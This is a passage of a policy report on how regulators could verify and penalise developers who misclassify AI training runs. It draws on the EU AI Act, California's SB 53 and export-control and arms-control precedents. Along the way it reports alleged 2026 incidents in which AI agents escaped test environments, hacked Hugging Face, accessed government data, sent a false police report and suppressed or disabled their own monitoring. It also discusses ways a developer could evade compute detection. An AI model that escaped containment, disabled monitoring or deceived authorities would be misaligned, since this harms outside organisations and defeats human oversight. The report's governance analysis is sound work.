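The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. During that year, according to the Commission, its AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) suggests that the new powers could add to tension with American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission does not appear to have penalised any provider for a late or missing notification, but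 it has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to conclude much.

### How many models have providers notified?

The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission had apparently not published a list by 1 December 2026.

Other figures are too imprecise to fill the gap. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (December 2024) attributed these models to "a handful of companies". In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably soon pass the threshold. Both could be right, since five companies with eight models each would have forty. The Commission also says that most of the "relevant providers" have signed its code of practice, so officials must have some idea of who those providers are, but they have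 not published a count, and it would cover companies rather than models.

Even an official number would be hard to check against an independent count. Outsiders usually have to estimate a model's compute from its size, its speed or hints from the developer. If their estimate is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and could be wrong by 30% either way, the true figure may be on either side of the threshold. Several releases that share one pretraining run may also count as one model under the law but as separate entries in a researcher's database. And a model that nobody offers in the EU needs no notification. So an independent count of 40 models and an official count of 25 would not prove that 15 providers had broken the law. To find out whether any had, someone would have to check the missing models one at a time, as San Diego's water inspectors had to visit the businesses on the city's list.

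The secrecy weakens self-classification generally. If the Commission published its list, a provider could check whether models similar in size to its own were on it, and competitors could report models they thought were missing. Publication could reveal roughly how much compute a company had used, which companies regard as sensitive, but a list of names alone would reveal little more than that each model had passed 10²⁵ FLOP.

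### Deciding whether a system is "high-risk"

The AI Act also classifies finished AI systems by use, and the provider again makes the first decision. Systems for sensitive areas listed in the Act, such as hiring, education, credit and border control, are normally high-risk and must meet requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. But under Article 6, as adopted in 2024, a provider may conclude that its system is exempt because it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights.

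Four kinds of task can qualify for the exemption:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work a person has already finished
- spotting patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement
- preparing material for an assessment that someone else will make

A program that converts job applications to a common format would probably be exempt. A program that profiles the applicants is always high-risk, even if the provider regards its output as preparatory. A program that summarises each application in a paragraph is harder to classify, because the summary is preparatory but a recruiter with 500 applications may read nothing else.

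This works much like a class authorization. The provider must write down its reasoning before it sells the system and show the document to an authority that asks. But the conditions concern purpose and influence, so an auditor can't check them by recalculating a number, such as a FLOP total.

Under Article 80, a national authority that has good reason to doubt a provider's classification evaluates the system. If it finds the system to be high-risk, it orders the provider to comply by a deadline. The provider faces fines if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time faces no fine under this article. An AI training authority would need to separate error from misuse in roughly the same way, and would face the same difficulty of determining what the provider intended.

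The 2026 Omnibus postponed all of this. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, identifies the amending law as Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. As National Law Review reported, the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. The duties for the listed areas would otherwise have begun in August 2026.

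The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus also aimed to lighten registration for providers that consider themselves exempt because their systems carry no significant risk. The original Act required them to enter these systems in an EU database anyway. Authorities can use the entries to see who has claimed the exemption. Without them, they would have to search the market for exempted systems. California had the same difficulty identifying businesses that claimed stormwater exemptions until it required them to declare the exemption when they applied for a licence.

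No study seems to have measured how often providers wrongly apply the high-risk exemption, and there will be no enforcement data until the duties begin. The closest comparison is still the California finding that about a quarter of businesses wrongly claimed the stormwater rules did not apply to them. Applying that rate to AI companies would be a guess, because they tend to have more lawyers than businesses such as scrapyards but also face much vaguer conditions.

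### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California leaves even more of the classification to the developer. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and forbids misleading statements about whether they follow it. The framework must address catastrophic risks, meaning risks of incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Because the developer writes the framework, it defines the risk categories and decides which ones its own models belong in.

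OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and rated it High for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group said the framework required special safeguards against a model at this level deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

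OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework was meant to require these safeguards only when a High cyber rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts agreed. If the framework required the safeguards for every High model, or if this model did have long-range autonomy, OpenAI should have had them in place.

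The first part depends on what OpenAI meant when it wrote the framework. In *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI concedes that the existing wording is "ambiguous" and could suggest that every High model needs the safeguards for internal use. It says it realised this only recently and will clarify the wording in future versions of the framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

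The second part is a question of evidence, and OpenAI treated doubt in two different ways in its safety report. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. On autonomy, it had no robust test and relied on substitutes, and it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. The Midas Project objected that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model already led the field in completing tasks by itself. Neither approach to doubt is unreasonable alone, but a company that can choose between them at each step can give a model near the threshold almost any classification.

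According to the report, OpenAI had been monitoring its internally used models for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use. If the watchdog's reading is right, OpenAI's own account suggests that the company fell short.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of 1 December 2026, there seems to have been no finding, penalty or dismissal under SB 53 over this release. Both sides can therefore still claim to be right, and other developers have not learned how the state interprets such a framework.

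An authority for AI training could avoid much of this by writing the class conditions itself and stating who has the burden of proof. For example, it might treat a run as outside the class unless the developer can show that it is inside. That would wrongly exclude more runs, but every developer would resolve uncertainty in the same direction.

### Whether OpenAI's models had reached "Critical"

The argument resumed in July, when agents running on OpenAI's models (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) left a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several safety experts said the models appeared to have reached the Critical level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI had promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

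Under the framework, a model counts as Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that the Hugging Face incident met the definition on a plain reading. But he also pointed out that the first alternative covers flaws "of all severity levels". If that means the model must show it can exploit the most serious kind, the incident may not have been enough.

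OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. Johnston also said that OpenAI had denied during the February dispute that its model had long-range autonomy, but that these models had worked by themselves for days. He asked where the safeguards were now.

Self-classification is harder to rely on when a category forces a developer to stop work than when it only adds duties, as the EU's does. A Critical classification requires a halt under OpenAI's framework, and leaving the permitted class would require one under a moratorium. Developers would probably read unclear definitions less strictly when the result is a halt than when it is more paperwork.

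### When agents reached outside systems

The Hugging Face incident was one of several security failures in 2026 that happened during testing and other use. None was a misclassification of a training run. They matter here because they show how quickly developers notice that their own activity has gone outside the permitted limits and tell someone, and a self-classification system would depend on this too. A dash in the table means the date is unknown.

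| Developer and outside party | Event (2026) | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication | First to reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face alerted OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: Australian government health data | June | – | – | By 23 September | Unclear |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
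| Anthropic: Philadelphia police | – | – | – | By 12 October | Unclear |
| Meta: outside systems | – | – | – | Within days of OpenAI's announcement | Meta |
| Google | No dated incident known | – | – | – | – |

The Hugging Face attack is the only case with a complete set of dates. Most come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and Fortune's coverage of it, and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) gives the date of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI concluded a week after the attack ended that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly a day later. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack by then.

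The delay may have been longer than one week. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's systems. If that is true, the delay should be counted from the first escape.

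For the Australian case, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on government websites in June. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four nonprofits against five AI developers, cites press reports from 23 September about an Australian government health database. If these are the same incident, as seems likely, the public heard of it 85 to 114 days after it happened. OpenAI says it notified affected organisations, but without the date of each notice, nobody can tell how much of that time passed before OpenAI learned of the incident and how much passed afterwards.

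Anthropic published its first three cases on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Anadolu Agency reported that month that they had occurred in misconfigured evaluations going back to April, so the oldest had gone unreported for at least three months. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted its competitors to search their own records. If so, it is a good sign that they disclosed what they found, but their routine checks had probably missed it.

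The nonprofits' complaint also alleges that Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. It also names Google as a defendant, but none of the examples in its opening paragraph involves Google. Google may have had, found or disclosed fewer incidents. OpenAI's spokesman has claimed that "every major AI lab" has identified the same challenge.

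The one case with full dates suggests that delay before discovery is a bigger problem than delay in reporting. EPA's Audit Policy gives a company 21 days from discovery to disclose a violation, and OpenAI took one day. But a deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten the week or months that can pass before it. A duty to check, such as a weekly comparison of logged compute with the class limit, would help a training authority more. The authority should also have a source of records that the developer's own systems cannot alter. According to Associated Press's account of the Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

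### The 80 incidents, and why they give no rate

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK adds that these are cases the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

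Nobody has published how many tests OpenAI ran, so the number cannot be converted into an error rate. Eighty failures would be a rate of 1% in 8,000 tests but 0.01% in 800,000. The meaning of "lost control" is also uncertain. The nonprofits describe companies investigating "dozens, then hundreds, then thousands" of autonomous attacks and similar events, and this increase may well reflect a wider definition as much as worse behaviour.

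A public record can omit many incidents that a company knows about. An estimate based on OpenAI's announcements of how often such incidents happen would have been too low by an unknown amount. Estimates for the other developers would have the same problem, since none of them has given a comparable total.

### A gap in the duty to report

California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI broke no reporting rule by waiting for its own investigation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. The law was the first of its kind in the United States, and OpenAI had opposed it.

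In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defines as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The definition is narrow because an incident must meet both conditions. A false tip to the police would probably not qualify, since it exposes no confidential information. Getting vote counts from behind a paywall might not qualify either, since the counts may not be confidential. Developers would have to decide whether each incident was reportable, so the amendment would add another self-classification to those already in the law.

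The proposal is still useful for a moratorium, where the dangerous period also comes before release. If developers have to report a model only once it is public, a developer could exceed its training limit, discover the error and delete the model without telling anyone.

### Disclosures that became evidence

On 16 November California sued OpenAI under state unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The complaint accuses the company of failing to follow its own internal policies. That accusation is similar to the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, but the complaint's title page cites neither SB 53 nor that release. The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose civil penalties. No court has ruled on the claims.

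According to NPR, the state's suit against OpenAI drew partly on the company's own disclosures. Other companies could easily conclude that it is safer to publish less. Industry made much the same complaint about environmental audits such as the one at Coors's brewery. OpenAI's spokesman says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" and that the company has worked constructively with the Attorney General.

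The state responds that OpenAI disclosed too little. It alleges that the company responded to its subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted letters, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Fifteen or more other states may want the same information, since the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a coalition of 15 that has demanded it.

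OpenAI's reports would fare differently under the American export-control test. Its July announcement might have earned credit as voluntary, unless an agency had already begun an inquiry after Hugging Face went public. OpenAI gave the figure of 80 later. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates the state's formal investigation and subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK puts a subpoena in October. If OpenAI gave the figure after either date, it could hardly claim to have volunteered incidents the state was already asking about. But neither SB 53 nor the laws in the lawsuit are known to offer a fixed discount for early reporting, so OpenAI had no published terms to weigh when deciding how much to reveal.

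## Detecting and penalizing a misclassified training run

A developer that trains past its limit leaves traces in its logs, the bill for its chips and its data centre's electricity use. No authority is known to have used such records to enforce a limit on AI training. Estimates of how well they would work are therefore inferences from technical research and from the experience of export, environmental and tax authorities.

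### What an auditor can learn from each record

The developer's own records contain the most detail. An auditor can recalculate the compute from configuration files, look for evidence of purpose in internal plans, and test the saved model to see what it can do. But the developer writes these records and can leave things out.

One partial safeguard is a "training transcript", a series of snapshots of the model's parameters that the developer saves during training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists it as one way to measure training. An auditor could load one snapshot, repeat the declared steps and check that the result closely matches the next snapshot. Repeating a random 2% of the earlier example run of 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP would take about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, or four to five days on 128 H100 chips at 40% utilization.

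A matching transcript shows that the declared training took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Suppose the developer rents its 2,048 H100s for 30 days, declares the 13.7-day run and says the chips answered users' questions the rest of the time. At the same utilization, they could have done another 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, enough for a second, larger run. To rule this out, the auditor needs a record from someone other than the developer, just as Japan's export authority gets records from customs.

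Companies that rent out chips already have such a record. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, their billing and operating data cover the type of chip, the hours used, the network layout and the power drawn. An authority could clear many customers from these data alone. An H100 can do at most about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations an hour, so a customer that has used fewer than 280,000 H100-hours can't have exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP in that format. The example run used about 673,000 H100-hours, so the authority would need to examine its classification more closely.

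The same paper describes a proposal for cloud providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and warn the customer at set fractions of a limit, without seeing its code or data. These warnings could alert an honest developer before it crossed the limit, but a dishonest one could avoid them by dividing its work among several providers. A developer that owns its chips would not receive them at all.

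Software classifiers have also identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but only where customers were not trying to disguise their work. Even that accuracy produces many false alarms when training is rare. If 50 of 1,000 jobs are training and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it flags about 48 training jobs and about 48 others. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unresolved whether providers' data can reliably show that a run has exceeded a compute threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that providers collect customers' declarations and use them as a reference point. An authority could then audit the customers whose declarations didn't match the measurements.

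Power meters in data centres would cover developers that own their chips. Training BLOOM, a large language model, drew about 150 kW on average. A meter can show that chips were busy, but it can't by itself distinguish training from other work, such as climate simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often meters would raise false alarms.

Counting operations on the chip itself would be more precise. H100s already do this, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and anyone with firmware access can reach them. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop secure on-chip controls, and another 4 years before enough chips have them.

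| Record | Compute | Purpose | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's logs, plans and saved models | Detailed, if complete | Best evidence, but the developer wrote it | An auditor can test the model |
| Cloud provider's records | Chip-hours, which set an upper limit | The customer's stated purpose | Nothing direct |
| Data-centre meters | A rough estimate | Possibly whether the chips were training | Nothing direct |
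| Secure on-chip counters (not yet available) | A close count | Nothing direct | Nothing direct |

An authority can therefore check compute against outside records but needs the developer's cooperation to check purpose and capability. Better cryptography may make developers more willing to cooperate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes confidential computing as a way for a customer to prove particular facts about a job without exposing its code or data.

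None of this helps with a data centre that the authority doesn't know about. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. A hidden cluster of 9,000 H100s at 40% utilization would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three days. The paper also reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, located the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch looked only for large facilities and used public sources, so governments could presumably find more.

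Hidden clusters matter mainly for deliberate violations, since a developer that miscounts has no reason to hide its cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for them through suppliers' documents and whistleblowers, and checking building designs for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Whistleblowers could help even if a developer spread its training over many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would let inspectors exclude data centres with too few chips for a large run, but warns that progress in distributed training could make this exclusion unsafe. Under the regime in *The Closing Window* (2026), governments would also consolidate and monitor small clusters if these could run catastrophically dangerous models.

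### How many runs to audit

If an authority audits n runs at random, and each has a chance e of being wrongly classified, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate | 10 audits | 30 audits | 100 audits | Audits for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 299 |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% | 59 |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Over 99% | 29 |
| 25% | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 11 |

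An error rate of 25%, roughly that of California's stormwater exemption claims, would show up almost immediately, but a rate of 1% could go unnoticed for years. The table's figures also depend on auditors recognising every error they examine. If they miss half, the chance of finding at least one error in 30 audits at a 5% error rate falls from 79% to 53%.

An authority that audits a random sample of runs is much more likely to find one unlawful run than to find them all. If 4 of 40 runs are unlawful and the authority audits 20, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four but only a 5% chance of finding all of them. Random audits are therefore a good way to learn whether a class works, but a poor way to catch the one run that might be dangerous. To be sure of catching that run, the authority has to audit every run.

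Auditing the largest training runs looks feasible. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with an estimated 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. By comparison, Britain's export inspectors made 383 checks in 2025, although auditing a training run would take more time and expertise than reviewing shipping documents.

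A strict moratorium would ban most runs of that size, so the runs in a permitted class would be smaller and more numerous. In May 2025 Epoch counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP. They had accumulated over several years, so the yearly number would still be manageable. But Epoch counts only publicly known models, and treats a base model and its later variants as one. An authority would also have to deal with unreleased models, failed runs and separate fine-tuning.

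The authority could not audit every training run below 10²² FLOP. One cluster of sixteen H100s could complete about fifty runs a year just under that limit, and the authority would have no list of who owned such clusters. It could instead audit every run above, for example, 10²³ FLOP and a random sample of the smaller runs it could identify.

Public information would not help much in choosing borderline cases. Epoch's estimates of compute from a model's test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the example run of 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP could easily appear to be 4.4 × 10²³ or 2.1 × 10²⁴.

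### Stopping the run and securing the model

When a developer misclassifies a training run, an authority can often undo part of the violation because the developer usually still has the model, at least until it releases the weights (the parameters) or someone steals them. An exporter, by contrast, may never recover a pump it has shipped.

How much a developer can undo depends on when it learns of the error. Suppose the example run, with its 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP of synthetic data, falls under a class that counts such data and has a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Training adds about 7 × 10²² FLOP a day, so the total passes the limit during the thirteenth day. If the developer notices its mistake after ten days, it has about two days left to shorten or stop the run before breaking the limit. If it notices after 13 days, the run is about 5% over. But the developer may have a snapshot from day 12 that is still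 within the class, and the authority could let it keep that version if it deletes all later ones.

Once the model is public, neither course works. Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to stop developers from training dangerous models, because governments would otherwise also have to control how people use them, which requires more invasive measures. A report during training can prevent harm that a later report could only help contain. An authority could therefore impose no penalty for an honest excess that the developer reports while a lawful snapshot still exists, but impose one once copies have left the developer's control.

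Reporting deadlines would have to be very short, because the whole example run takes less than 15 days. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, and an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have given them 72 hours, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

If training has already finished, the authority must decide what to do with the model. It could order deletion, as American regulators have done in cases that concerned data rather than compute. In a 2021 settlement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave Everalbum, a photo-app company, 90 days to delete models that it had built with illegally collected user data. The company later reported that it had done so, according to the law firm Mintz. Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews, lists similar orders against Weight Watchers, Ring, Edmodo, Rite Aid and Avast, but notes that deletion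 has rarely come up in litigation. Such orders depend heavily on trust, since a company can copy a model in far less than 90 days and its own report does not prove that no copy remains.

A deleted model can't be stolen. But *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright, calls deletion exceptionally harsh compared with storing the model for possible later use, because it wastes all the compute used in training. Deletion may also hurt others who did nothing wrong, such as a hospital that relies on software built with the model. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* argues that regulators should consider these effects throughout the supply chain and calls for a wider range of remedies.

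For a run near the limit, it is reasonable to seal the model until the authority decides. If the model appears dangerous, deleting it is much safer, because a seal would have to hold for decades.

While the model is sealed, the authority can review whether it would have licensed the run. If not, it can delete the model or keep it sealed. If it would have, deleting the model would waste useful work, but releasing it immediately would encourage developers to train first and apply later. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) describes a remedy from trade secret law that fits this case. A "head-start" injunction bars the use of a model for as long as lawful development would have taken. If an individual licence normally takes four months, the developer would wait four months, so skipping the application would save no time.

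A fine alone would leave the developer with the model's abilities. *Position* (2026) makes the same point about training on data that a company had no right to use. If the company only has to delete the data after the model ships, it keeps most of what it gained. The equivalent for compute would be charging a developer for its extra chip-hours and letting it sell the model.

### Asking before training

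A developer could avoid some errors by asking the authority how to classify a run. BIS offers this service for goods. In a commodity classification request, the exporter describes the item and either recommends a classification or explains which ambiguities kept it from choosing one. Under *15 C.F.R. § 750.2*, BIS must answer a complete request within 14 calendar days. For broader questions about how the rules apply, an exporter can request an advisory opinion, which should take 30 days.

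A developer could likewise submit its planned parameters, tokens, synthetic data, number format, chips and expected utilization, with the class it believes is right. The example developer can do the arithmetic itself, so the request would be most useful for questions of interpretation, such as whether its synthetic data count. An official could answer that in one sentence, and the answer would apply to every other developer in the same position.

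Publishing the answers would therefore save a lot of work. BIS's *Advisory Opinions* is a public list of selected opinions, some with identifying details removed. An AI authority could likewise publish the rule it applied without giving the model's name or exact size.

A ruling can protect a developer only if its limits are clear. BIS warns exporters not to cite a classification as evidence that the government has determined the item is subject to its export rules. A ruling on a training run's compute might similarly leave open whether the run used a forbidden training method. It would also cover only the run the developer described, so extra passes through the data would require a new calculation and perhaps a new ruling.

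Even a prompt ruling would take longer than many of these training runs. Fourteen days is slightly longer than the example run and almost five times as long as the radiology company's. Developers of small models would probably ask for a ruling only when a mistake could be expensive. If they asked about every run, the authority would in effect be licensing each one individually.

### What a fine could be based on

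Fines for export violations start from the value of the transaction, but a training run has no price. A legislature could instead base fines on the cost of the compute, the developer's turnover or the value of the model.

Compute cost is the easiest basis for a fine to check, because the developer has invoices. According to the law firm Pillsbury, SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. California's governor vetoed the bill in 2024, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports, so nobody has tested this approach. Its weakness is that the fine shrinks as more efficient methods make training cheaper, even if the model is just as dangerous or more capable.

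Turnover is a better measure of what a company can afford. The EU's *Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent infringement. The same ceiling applies if the provider supplies incorrect information or refuses access to the model for an evaluation. But turnover has little to do with how serious the violation is, so a large company that slightly exceeds a limit in a student project would face the same ceiling as one that secretly trains a frontier model.

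The model's value is the closest measure of the gain that a fine has to outweigh, but it is also the hardest to establish, because an unreleased model has no customers and the developer will argue that it is worthless. The authority might estimate it from forecasts the developer made before the investigation, much as regulators infer a system's purpose from sales material.

The table below compares maximum fines for two invented developers. The start-up has a turnover of €2 million, spent $1.7 million on compute (673,000 chip-hours at $2.50 each) and has a model worth $30 million. The large developer has a turnover of €20 billion, spent $150 million and has a model worth $2 billion.

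| Basis of the maximum | Start-up | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of compute cost | $0.17 million | $15 million |
| EU ceiling for general-purpose models | €15 million | €600 million |
| Full value of the model | $30 million | $2 billion |
| California's SB 53, per violation | Does not apply | $1 million |
| New York, first violation | Does not apply | $1 million |

The maximum fines in the American laws are much smaller. California's law, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), allows up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own safety framework. From 1 January 2027, New York will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). If a violation earned the large developer $2 billion, a $1 million fine would take 0.05% of the gain, which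 would not deter a company that cared only about money, even if detection were certain.

Both states first considered higher fines. Amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's ceilings were originally $10 million and $30 million, ten times the final amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's amendment also limited the stricter duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the same test California uses.

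These laws punish failures of transparency and reporting, not unlawful training, so they don't show what penalty a legislature would choose for violating a moratorium. A closer precedent might be the AI Act's maximum fine for banned practices, which is €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*. For the large developer, that would be €1.4 billion, which is still less than the model is worth, so the authority would have to take the model as well.

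### Penalties other than money

An authority can also withdraw a developer's right to use class authorizations, so that the developer must apply for an individual licence for each run. Britain and the United States already suspend exporters' privileges in serious cases. Losing this right could hurt a company that trains often more than a fine would, and the penalty works even if the company has no money. Individual applications also let reviewers look more closely at a developer whose judgement has failed.

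From 2027, New York law will bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, according to New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026). The fine for failing to file the statement, or to correct false information in it, is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). A full year of fines would total $365,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. The ban on operating without a statement should be a much stronger deterrent, if the state enforces it.

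Withdrawing a developer's class access means the authority has to review many harmless runs, and developers that expect to lose access after any error will be reluctant to report one. Withdrawal makes more sense as a response to concealment, repeated carelessness or deliberate misuse than to a first mistake that the developer discloses.

A developer loses a forfeited model whether the government uses it, seals it or destroys it. But a government that uses the model gains from the violation, and other governments may suspect that it planned to. Under a moratorium, governments should therefore seal or destroy forfeited models rather than transfer them to a ministry.

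Personal liability could deter people whom a company fine would not. An executive at a start-up that expects to go bankrupt if the run fails may not care how large the fine is. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a possible model. It requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one, but not for an honest mistake. A moratorium could likewise require a named officer to sign each classification record and punish only knowing falsehoods. If engineers risked prison for an honest error in a utilization figure, they would either refuse to sign or keep quiet about mistakes.

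### When a government learns of its own developer's error

A developer would normally report a misclassified run to its national authority. Under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, the government would then have to tell the Coalition Technical Body, which shares information about declared runs with the United States and China. So the admission could reach a foreign rival, along with details of the company's methods.

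A developer's government might prefer to say nothing about a misclassified run. The draft's presumption that an unauthorised run was aimed at superintelligence could expose that government to sanctions or worse. The developer may also be a national champion, or the government may want the model for itself. Even an innocent government would worry that nobody would believe its explanation. And developers that expected their government to be punished for their errors might be under pressure not to report them.

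The draft provides for three independent channels that make concealment riskier: foreign inspectors, challenge inspections and protected reporting lines for whistleblowers. A government that knows an engineer can contact the international body directly has a reason to report a misclassified run before the engineer does. But this works only if a government that reports is treated better than one that is caught, and the draft doesn't promise that for training runs.

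Arms control offers precedents for forgiving small errors. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a model for numerical limits. Because nobody could predict a test's yield exactly, the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. An AI agreement could treat an excess of a few per cent the same way, but it would need to cap the use of this allowance, or governments would plan to use it.

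Nuclear safeguards also let states correct the accounts of nuclear material they send to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency compares these accounts with facilities' records and its own measurements. It judges whether a declaration is complete as well as correct, so a state can't satisfy it by accurately reporting only part of its material.

In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that government scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier without declaring it. The agency's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the country to the UN Security Council. The board did refer Iran in 2006, after the agency discovered years of undeclared nuclear work. South Korea had worked with far smaller quantities and had powerful allies, so its disclosure can't fully explain why the board treated the two countries differently.

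Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that doubts another state's declaration can ask for clarification and must get an answer within ten days. States can also amend their declarations, but repeated amendments build trust only if each one brings the declaration closer to what inspectors find. Syria amended its declaration many times after it joined in 2013, yet inspectors continued to find gaps, and the amendments came to look like evidence of concealment.

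The AI draft has the beginnings of such a system. It requires governments to update their registers of large chip clusters every 90 days, which gives them a regular chance to correct mistakes. Honest governments would have a safer way to disclose if the draft also required a similar report for training runs and allowed a short period to correct errors without triggering the presumption about superintelligence. If a run may be dangerous, the government would have to halt training and seal the model when it reports the error, because waiting 90 days would leave the danger in place.

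### Self-assessment or prior approval

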